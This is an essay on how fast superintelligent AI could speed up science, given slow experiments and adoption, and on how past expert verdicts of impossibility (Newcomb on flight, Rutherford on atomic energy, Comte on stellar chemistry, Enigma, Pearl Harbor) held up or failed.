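Kevin Kelly makes the opposite case in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium named after his word for the belief that intelligence can solve problems by itself. He imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears one day in 2045, and he predicts that "not much" happens the next day. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations don't avoid the problem, because someone has to test them against the real thing at the real thing's pace.

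This is a strong argument against an overnight transformation but a weak one against a transformation within ten years. Kelly himself expects an AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would, so his advice that readers can "relax" doesn't follow. One scenario he criticizes has an AI solving protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours. AlphaFold later did something fairly close to this, although it relied on half a century of laboratory measurements, as Kelly would have expected. He is also too quick to say that nobody can hurry a cell, because researchers can often choose cells that divide faster. Many human cells take about a day to divide and some bacteria take 20 minutes, though what researchers learn from bacteria may not be true of people.

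Amodei's position lies between Kelly's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of something adds. More pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes, and he thinks a world with plenty of intelligence will similarly be limited by shortages of other things. The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos, human institutions and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold an AI back severely at first, but thinks it would find ways around most of them over time.

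For biology, he guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one big discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing cells, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

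CRISPR is a good answer to Kelly, because much of what was missing there does seem to have been an idea. But Amodei chose his examples knowing how they turned out, and a discovery tends to look overdue once someone has made it. The same few people may also keep succeeding partly because success brings them money, equipment and assistants. If we put his tenfold gain into the formula and make thinking instant, f is 0.9. That seems reasonable, perhaps even generous, for a field that spends so much time waiting for cells. But he also expects AI to improve the experiments, so he doesn't need f to be that high.

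Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both could mean going a hundred times as fast, but a single year leaves less time for experiments that must be done in sequence. Suppose a treatment needs five rounds of animal experiments, each lasting three months and each depending on the one before. A thousand laboratories could develop a thousand treatments at once, but none would finish in less than 15 months.

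Thinking can take up very little of the time needed to develop a vaccine. Moderna's scientists settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, though they drew on many years of earlier research. Regulators allowed its use that December, so faster design would have saved almost no time. Amodei argues that regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months instead of nine. That would have saved much more time, but it depends on institutions rather than anyone's intelligence.

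Gains in lifespan are even harder to confirm. Amodei thinks AI-assisted biology might double the human lifespan, but he notes that people might not know for certain within the ten years that it had worked. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, which would let researchers test a drug without waiting for people to grow old. This is the kind of faster test Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But before trusting a marker, researchers would have to show that it predicts how long people live, which requires either old records that contain the right measurements or a long wait for new data.

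### Practice and adoption

An AI might also need the outside world to become good at a task. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, argues that systems get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies have no data for practising most things. The internet has plenty of writing about how to run a business but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because customers and voters reveal what they want only when someone offers them a choice. He compares this with the board game Twilight Imperium, in which he spends weeks planning a strategy alone and the other players ruin it almost at once.

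Programming is an exception, since a program consists entirely of text. An AI that learned quickly on the job would be another, because it could be deployed knowing little and catch up. Reed replies that its designers would need varied real problems to test whether they had built such a learner. That is a fair reason to expect delay, but millions of users bring AI companies new problems every day, so an AI that improves entirely in isolation is not the most important case.

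Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on what happens after a system works. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. In slides on the argument, Narayanan predicts that transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He compares AI with the electrification of factories. Many owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

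Prospect, which describes their work, gives two more recent examples. Hospitals have tried AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but these often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road. In both cases, the software performed well long before it was reliable.

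*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that tests often exaggerate how useful AI is and that institutions change slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. Also, the evidence from hospitals, drivers and factory owners is about customers, who can refuse a product or wait until it is reliable. An AI acting for itself, or for a company that uses it in-house, needs far fewer people to agree, though it would still have to wait for experiments.

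### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematicians don't need physical experiments, so f should be close to 1 and AI should speed them up enormously. In one sense it has. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, and on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

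Checking has gone much more slowly. Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can work out how often the model succeeds.

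Some of the papers are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague said he would have thrown the paper away if he had received it as a journal editor.

Mathematicians have spent far longer trying to follow OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, than the model spent producing it. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI released it on 8 September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians were still trying to follow it when they met in London on 29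 October, 51 days later. If those days count as part of the job, the model's 105 hours were about 8 per cent of the total, so an instant solution would have saved little time. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge also found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution.

People need to understand a proof to build on it, but an AI could use a result without understanding the proof, as long as the result was correct. A Lean proof of the correct statement would often be enough, and the 51 days would not delay the AI. The slow checking is therefore good evidence about how fast human mathematics can absorb AI's work, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI could go on its own.

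### Biology at the bench

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen disputed how much credit Claude deserved. The group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

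Both accounts can be true, since an AI can contribute a real insight to work that others have nearly finished. But if the group is right, the case is weak evidence of how fast an AI could have made the discovery from the beginning. If an AI instantly did the thinking that took up the last month of a four-year project, it would shorten the project by about 2 per cent.

A controlled trial gives firmer evidence, though about beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly split 153 novices into two groups and gave them laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, too few to show a difference in either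 direction. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

The result fits Kelly's view that knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. It doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, and it concerns models that are more than a year old, used by people with little practice. A superintelligence could instead direct skilled technicians or laboratory robots, which the trial didn't test.

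### More code than products

Software is an intermediate case, because programmers can test most of their work in seconds but still have to produce something that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while releases of software rose by only 30 per cent and downloads showed no corresponding increase. MIT Sloan (2026) describes their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

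An increase of 180 per cent means 2.8 times as much coding, and an increase of 30 per cent means 1.3 times as many releases. With k at 2.8 and an overall gain of 1.3, the formula gives an f of about 0.36, so writing code would account for roughly a third of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent. This estimate is crude, because the 180 per cent is the top of a range, and programmers may be putting more into each release or writing code they never meant to publish.

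Some of the other work is review. SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix faults in real programs, and Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain those programs would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. Better AI could take over much of the reviewing too, which would raise f, but it couldn't make users want more programs.

An AI that writes code to improve itself has to test whether the new code works, even if it doesn't need to download anything. Testing a new way of training large models can require running thousands of chips for weeks.

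## How past verdicts of impossibility turned out

Slow experiments are a reason to predict that a feat won't happen soon, and such predictions are often right. Predicting that it will never happen is a stronger claim, and several eminent people have made it shortly before somebody proved them wrong. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, part of *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke (1962) proposed the rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes this rule, now called Clarke's first law, with approval.

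Clarke was partly joking, since he wrote that "elderly" in physics means over thirty, but he also made a serious distinction between two ways of going wrong. In a *failure of nerve*, the expert has all the facts he needs but won't follow them to their conclusion. In a *failure of imagination*, he reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example of failed nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that aeroplanes were impractical. His examples of failed imagination are the physicist Ernest Rutherford on nuclear energy and the philosopher Auguste Comte on the chemistry of the stars. The three men's original texts show more specific mistakes than a lack of nerve or imagination.

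### Newcomb and the flying machine

In October 1903 a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac. Newcomb published an essay on flight that month, on the 22nd according to Today in Science History, and reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He began with the argument from birds and rejected it. "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly," he wrote, because a man weighs more than any flying bird and a machine would have to carry him as well as itself. That objection is sound, but it leaves open whether human flight is possible, and Newcomb went on to argue that it was not.

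Newcomb's main argument was that larger machines are harder to keep in the air. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the first successful flying machine would be the smallest one possible. Two years earlier, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, he had predicted that a watchmaker would build it and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

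The scaling law is correct, but lift also depends on speed. It is proportional to

wing area × speed²,

so the doubled machine can still fly if it goes √2 times as fast, or about 41 per cent faster. Newcomb knew that speed helps. Earlier in the same essay he said that a tilted plane could bear any weight if it moved fast enough, and that one ten feet square could hold up a man at no more than a few hundred feet a second. The power needed does grow faster than the weight, by a factor of about 11 for each doubling, and he was right that an engine enlarged in the same way would gain less than eightfold. So any given design has a maximum size. To find out whether a machine with a man aboard would exceed it, Newcomb needed to put in the weight and power of a real engine, and his essay contains no such calculation.

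The machine that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the essay appeared, weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and flew at about 45 feet a second relative to the air. Suppose that with its engine off it would glide eight feet forward for every foot it fell. To fly level, it then needs a thrust of an eighth of its weight, or about 94 pounds. At that speed, this takes about 4,200 foot-pounds a second, or 7.7 horsepower. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower, so they could lose a third of its power in the propellers and still fly.

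Glider flights could have supplied the missing figures. In *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute argues that useful trials need a full-sized machine carrying a person, because models seldom fly the same way twice. He and others had made such flights in gliders in the 1890s. Newcomb discussed fleas, condors and an imaginary flyer small enough to fit in a watch-case, but he did not discuss gliders.

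Newcomb's other objections depended on narrow assumptions about the design. He asked how a pilot moving at several hundred feet a second could land, but the speed was that high because he assumed only 100 square feet of wing. The Wrights used about 510. In 1901 he had asked for a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, which nearly meets his weight limit. It wouldn't be stiff enough, but the Wrights got the stiffness they needed from a wooden frame, cloth and wire. Newcomb also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's suggestion that an inventor could escape the scaling law by combining many small machines instead of enlarging one, and asked only how to combine them. The Wrights' two thin wings, braced against each other, were a modest version of the same idea.

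Newcomb limited his verdict to "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force", and considered it as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. It was wrong even with that limit, because the Wrights used only known substances, machinery and forces. He wasn't obviously timid. In the essay he recommended an airship 200 feet across and at least 800 feet long, and suggested that it might easily outrun an Atlantic liner. The *Hindenburg*, an airship 804 feet long, did so in 1936. Newcomb was willing to follow a calculation to a strange conclusion, but he didn't finish the calculation for the aeroplane.

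The news spread slowly. *Popular Science Monthly* surveyed aeronautics in March 1904, when, according to Today in Science History's *Octave Chanute*, people didn't yet appreciate what the Wrights had done. That may be why Newcomb reprinted his verdict in 1906. A few years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it against him.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

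Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about nuclear energy at a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. There is no agreed text of his remark, and the versions differ on how much he ruled out.

| Version | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| *The Times*, 12 September 1933 | Getting power by transforming atoms, after a description of one inefficient method |
| *Nature*, 16 September 1933 | Getting power from transmuting atoms |
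| A version that historians quote | Doing so with present means and present knowledge |
| A biography of 1939 | Doing so at commercial value now, and probably ever |

The physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) gives the newspaper and *Nature* versions of Rutherford's remark. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the version about present means, and a footnote in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) gives the biography's version. Rutherford was wrong within ten years if he said "ever", but right if he said "with our present knowledge", because nobody in 1933 knew of a reaction that would work.

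His reasoning was about the machine that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used in his laboratory in 1932 to split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. At 250,000 volts, a proton carries 250,000 electronvolts (a unit of energy), and each lithium nucleus that splits releases about 17 million, roughly 70 times as much. The machine would therefore break even if one proton in 70 split a nucleus. Cockcroft and Walton reported a yield of about one in a billion. They were putting in more than ten million times as much energy as they got out, and no foreseeable improvement would make up the difference.

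The yield is low largely because protons and nuclei both have a positive charge and repel each other. According to Mainstream Weekly, Edward Teller, who later helped invent the hydrogen bomb, heard Rutherford argue in the mid-1930s that this repulsion keeps the energy safely locked in. But the repulsion doesn't affect neutrons, which have no charge, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* points out that even the report in *The Times* briefly mentioned using neutrons to transform atoms.

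The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. While crossing a street, he thought of an element whose nuclei would each absorb one neutron, split, and give off two. Each split would cause two more, and only the first would need energy from outside. After 80 doublings, one generation would contain 2^80 splits, or about 10^24, enough to use up nearly half a kilogram of uranium. Jardine notes in *A Point of View* that Szilard told two versions of the story, one in which he had the idea when he read the newspaper and another in which it took weeks of thought.

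Szilard had refuted the general argument without finding anything that worked. His first candidate, beryllium, seemed promising because physicists had the wrong mass for helium. With the correct mass, beryllium is stable. The historian who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that one reaction in the patent Szilard applied for in 1934 absorbs energy instead of releasing it, and that others depend on clusters of neutrons nobody had observed. He thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time. A reader replies that this is too harsh, because Rutherford himself had suggested in 1920 that such clusters might exist. Szilard did mention uranium in a passage he removed before the patent appeared, but he expected it to work in a different way.

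German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, and physicists soon understood what had happened. Even then, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 per cent, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It. His team produced one in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi's estimate had allowed for that result, unlike the verdict of "moonshine".

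Some historians doubt that Rutherford's forecast was sincere. According to Backreaction, John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes his fear that someone would release the energy before people had learned to live in peace, which he voiced publicly in 1916. He had also joked in 1903 that a suitable "detonator" might set off a wave of disintegration through all matter. He had thus imagined something like a chain reaction 30 years before Szilard, which makes it hard to accept Clarke's view that his imagination failed.

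The best evidence against Jenkin is a private letter that Badash and colleagues quote. In it, Rutherford told an old friend not to be alarmed, because if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Rutherford had no obvious reason to mislead the friend, and *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper interview, shows that he had doubts well before the neutron was discovered. Badash and colleagues think he was probably just irritated by wild speculation. The letter may date from long before 1933, though, so it can't rule out a later change of mind.

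The letter's argument, that a chain reaction would have happened long ago on this ancient planet if it were possible, is also wrong. It resembles the claim that if a better ribosome were possible, some cell would already have it. Chain reactions had in fact happened, but nobody had looked in the right place. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained them about two billion years ago.

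### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

In 1835 Comte wrote that people could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of heavenly bodies but could never know anything about their chemical makeup. He cited no law of nature that made such knowledge impossible. He seems to have reasoned that nobody could fetch a sample, and that light from a distant object shows only where the object is and how it moves.

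But light also carries chemical information. Hot sodium gives off yellow light at two wavelengths, 589.0 and 589.6 nanometres, and cooler sodium vapour absorbs the same two. Sunlight has dark lines at those wavelengths, so the Sun's atmosphere contains sodium. The German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff worked this out in 1859, two years after Comte died, and within a few years astronomers were identifying elements in other stars. In 1901 Newcomb wrote that astronomers could tell what gases were erupting from a distant star as readily as a chemist could analyse an ordinary substance.

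Clarke is too generous when he excuses Comte on the ground that no one could have imagined the spectroscope, the instrument that spreads light into its colours. Joseph von Fraunhofer mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight in 1814 and also saw lines in the light of bright stars. In the 1820s John Herschel and William Henry Fox Talbot suggested identifying substances by the colours they give to a flame. The main ideas and observations were therefore in print before Comte wrote, although nobody had combined them. His mistake mixes Clarke's two kinds of failure, and I suspect a closer look would show the same of many others.

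Comte's second claim has lasted longer. He thought people had even less hope of learning about living things on other worlds, and so far nobody has found any, though that doesn't show that nobody ever will.

### Verdicts that held

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and dividing any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. All four verdicts have held for 250 years.

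Academicians were tired of checking failed attempts, but the geometrical problems were not proved insoluble until later. A geometer with a ruler and compass can construct only lengths that come from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Squaring a circle of radius 1 requires a length of √π. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not the solution of any equation built from whole numbers and powers of the unknown, so no sequence of those steps can produce √π. The proof rules out only an exact construction, and an approximate one can have an error far smaller than the width of a pencil line.

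Perpetual motion and flight once looked like similar follies. An editorial in *Scientific American* from December 1848, reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books, calls them "very old and unfortunate acquaintances". Both had a long history of failed inventors, so a reader couldn't have judged from the failures alone which verdict would hold. Birds showed that flight was possible, whereas nothing runs for ever without a source of energy. Radium briefly seemed to be an exception. Newcomb wrote that a few specks of it almost embodied perpetual motion, since it gave off heat year after year with no visible fuel. Physicists found that the heat came from energy stored in radium's nuclei, a source they hadn't known about, so it didn't violate the conservation of energy.

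Newcomb also judged, correctly, that explosions in the sky could not bring rain. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas that tried this, and he compared it to making a high tide in New York Harbor with dynamite, because a blast can't supply the moist air that rain requires. Later experimenters got some extra rain or snow from suitable clouds by scattering dry ice or silver iodide in them, though this too works only if the moisture is already there. It would therefore be wrong to extend Newcomb's verdict on explosions to every kind of rainmaking.

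### Feats that came late

People also often make the opposite mistake, expecting feats that turn out to be infeasible, but they seldom become famous for it. In the early 1900s newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world at thirty miles an hour. An ounce does hold about enough energy for the trip, but releases it over thousands of years. It gives off roughly 4.6 watts, and fifty horsepower is 37,000 watts, so the car would need about 8,000 times as much radium. Badash and colleagues record that the promised radium-powered vehicles and home heating never appeared. People who expected atomic power were right that the energy existed, but it took half a century to arrive and came from a source they hadn't expected.

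The English mathematician Charles Babbage planned a mechanical general-purpose computer in the 1830s, but nobody had a working machine of that kind until the 1940s. Clarke blames the lack of precise enough engineering. But in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating part of one of Babbage's simpler machines, using tolerances that engineers of his day could have met, and it worked. Lack of money and quarrels with his engineer probably stopped Babbage as much as imprecise parts did. After his death, a biographer wrote that the general-purpose machine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility for ever. That prediction has held so far, since nobody has built the whole machine, but electronic computers have made it unnecessary.

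In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades people would find a way to control the release of energy from nuclear fusion. The Sun was already an existence proof of fusion, but more than seventy years after his prediction, no power station runs on it yet.

### Why lists of wrong predictions mislead

Clarke supports his law with striking examples of experts' mistakes, and this introduces a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when someone chooses examples because of how they turned out. Suppose experts have called 1,000 things impossible and been right about 950 of them. A book about the other 50 would include only experts who were wrong. Its readers may well conclude that experts are nearly always wrong when they call something impossible, although in this example they are wrong one time in twenty.

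Mistaken verdicts of impossibility also stand out because their refutation is an event with a date and often a photograph. When a verdict holds, as with perpetual motion, there is no event to report. People also tend to remember the boldest version of what an expert said. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" became famous, but his qualifier "with our present knowledge" is often left out.

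Some researchers have avoided part of this problem by scoring every forecast in a set. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, while forecasts in the other fields were mostly wrong or too early.

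In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Kott and Perconti found the forecasts quite accurate overall. As in Albright's study, the forecasters did better on technologies that gather and process information than on those meant mainly to have physical effects.

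In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It judged roughly half of Asimov's and Clarke's clear predictions correct, and a much smaller share of Heinlein's. Clarke's record is respectable over several decades but well short of the "almost certainly" in his law. However, the law is about what is possible rather than what will happen, and many of his predictions failed only because he expected things too soon.

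None of these studies scored verdicts of impossibility, so we still don't know what share of those verdicts turn out wrong. They do show that informed people often expect too much. Kahn and Wiener called the innovations they predicted "very likely", but most had not arrived by the date they gave. The scores also depend on which forecasts people published and on someone's judgement of whether a vague prediction came true.

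### Claims about what AI can't do

AI has a long history of both mistakes. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, forty years later rather than ten. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

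The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked such forecasts in a 1965 report, pointing out that no program could yet play even amateur chess, although Simon and Newell's forecast put the world championship only two years away. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him, but he had been describing the programs of 1965, and he was right to doubt the championship forecast. Like Rutherford, he is famous for a stronger claim than he is known to have made.

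In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, and perhaps longer. Nineteen years later, in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for a program to win by searching through them, as chess programs largely did. But AlphaGo had learned to judge positions by studying human games and playing against itself, so it needed to examine only a small fraction of the possible moves.

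In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that a system trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He argued that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't know it. By the end of that year ChatGPT could answer such questions correctly. Much as Comte had underestimated how much information starlight contains, LeCun underestimated how much text contains, because sentences about tables and falling cups are full of indirect clues. LeCun could fairly reply that a right answer to one question doesn't show a general grasp of how objects behave, but that is a different claim and would need a stated test.

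In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced the first problems in FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve the ones he had seen for at least several years. Epoch later added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved.

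Those two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath as a whole. Some early failures may have been the fault of the test. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no system got credit for any of them, the early score on the sound problems would have been only about 9 per cent, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise. The score of 5 per cent measured what systems could do in July 2025, and anyone who took it as a sign of a lasting limit was wrong within fourteen months.

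Careful forecasters have made the same kind of mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and experts how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters said 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. One unlikely event doesn't prove that a probability was too low, but the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) found more broadly that recent results on benchmarks, or standard tests, suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

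By contrast, forecasts about AI in the workplace have often been too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs have since become very good at finding particular problems in scans, but ten years later hospitals still train and employ radiologists, who also handle unusual cases, answer other doctors' questions and take legal responsibility. The contrast with the Olympiad resembles what Albright found in the forecasts from 1967. People have tended to expect too little of AI on tasks that a computer can do and check alone, and too much when it has to work in settings such as hospitals and roads.

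### What separated the good verdicts from the bad

The clearest difference between the verdicts that held up and those that failed is how many methods the argument covered. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, and Lindemann's proof applies to every construction with ruler and compass. Newcomb's argument covered only enlarged copies of one design, Rutherford's covered only charged particles fired at a target, and the case against computer Go covered only search. In each of these three cases, sceptics had good reasons to reject one method but wrongly concluded that the goal was impossible. Sceptics about predicting how proteins fold made the same mistake.

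A verdict of impossibility is also less credible when something already does the thing in question. Birds should have made people wary of saying "never" about flight, as uranium and the Sun should have about nuclear energy, and human mathematicians are a reason for similar caution about proofs. No one has ever found an example of perpetual motion. Existing examples give almost no help in predicting when a feat will be achieved, though. Bhabha had the example of the Sun in 1955 when he expected fusion within twenty years, and he was wrong.

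When no law forbids a feat, the obstacle is usually a quantity, such as the weight of an engine or the amount of computation required. A sceptic can then say how large the shortfall is and how fast it is shrinking. Rutherford's shortfall was more than ten million to one, and he was right that nobody would close it by improving the machine. Newcomb's was small enough that a light petrol engine closed it, and he would have seen this if he had done the calculation. Neither man could have learned from such a calculation whether another method would avoid the obstacle, so a sceptic who is right that a feat is impossible with present methods is still guessing when he says it will never be done.

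People could have made most of these checks when the verdicts were new. A verdict that fails a check lacks support, but it may still be true. Beryllium can't sustain a chain reaction, for example, but in 1934 nobody had a good argument for that because the published mass of helium was wrong.

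## The costs of ruling out too much or too little

Wrongly calling something impossible does harm only if people act on the claim. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power provoked Szilard into looking for a way to release it. But most people believe an expert who rules something out. Organizations pay for defences against the dangers they believe in, assign someone to watch for early signs, and plan what to do if the defences fail. A manager who asks for money to prevent something considered impossible looks foolish. So nobody watches for it, and signs that might have revealed the mistake go unnoticed.

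That is a plausible account of complacency, and two episodes from the Second World War seem to illustrate it. Neither fits it perfectly.

### Enigma and the number of settings

German forces encrypted their messages with Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another and changed the replacement at every keystroke. In the army's wartime version, an operator put three of five rotors in some order (60 ways), turned each to one of 26 starting positions (17,576 ways) and swapped ten pairs of letters with cables (about 150 trillion ways). That gives about 1.6 × 10^20 settings. Trying them all at a million a second would take about five million years.

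The calculation was right, but it covered only trying every setting. Polish mathematicians had broken an earlier version of Enigma in 1932. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, which helped codebreakers work out where a guessed phrase could fit in a message. At Bletchley Park in England, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed machines that used such a phrase to test about a million rotor settings without trying every arrangement of the cables.

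After losing a string of supply ships in 1941, the German navy investigated whether the enemy was reading its messages, and it investigated again several times later. Each time, investigators cleared Enigma and blamed something else, such as spies or radar. The historian R. A. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006), attributes this partly to faith in the machine's huge number of settings and partly to rivalry among the agencies responsible for codes. Captured German codebreakers said after the war that they had known Enigma could be broken in theory but hadn't believed that anyone would go to the trouble.

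Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, remained suspicious. In February 1942 his Atlantic boats began using a version of the Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park couldn't read their messages for about ten months. The precaution worked for a while, even though officials had judged it unnecessary.

The German verdict that Enigma was unbreakable didn't stop investigations, but it probably did real damage because it made investigators prefer any other explanation for what they found. The Allies encouraged those explanations, for example by sending a plane to "discover" a convoy they already knew about. Replacing tens of thousands of machines in wartime would also have been expensive, even if the Germans had doubted them. The British had no comparable faith in an unbreakable machine, yet German codebreakers read a British convoy cipher for long periods until the Admiralty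 replaced it in June 1943.

### Shallow water at Pearl Harbor

A torpedo dropped from a plane plunges before it levels out, and in shallow water it may hit the bottom. In February 1941 Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, wrote to Admiral Husband Kimmel at Pearl Harbor that torpedo planes needed at least 75 feet of water. The harbour was about 40 feet deep. Stark concluded that the ships had little need for anti-torpedo nets, and added that the harbour was too crowded for the existing kind.

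The Japanese navy fitted its torpedoes with wooden fins and trained its crews to drop them from very low altitude. On 7 December, forty of its planes attacked with these torpedoes. The battleships had no nets around them, and the torpedoes sank the *Oklahoma* and *West Virginia* and helped to sink the *California*.

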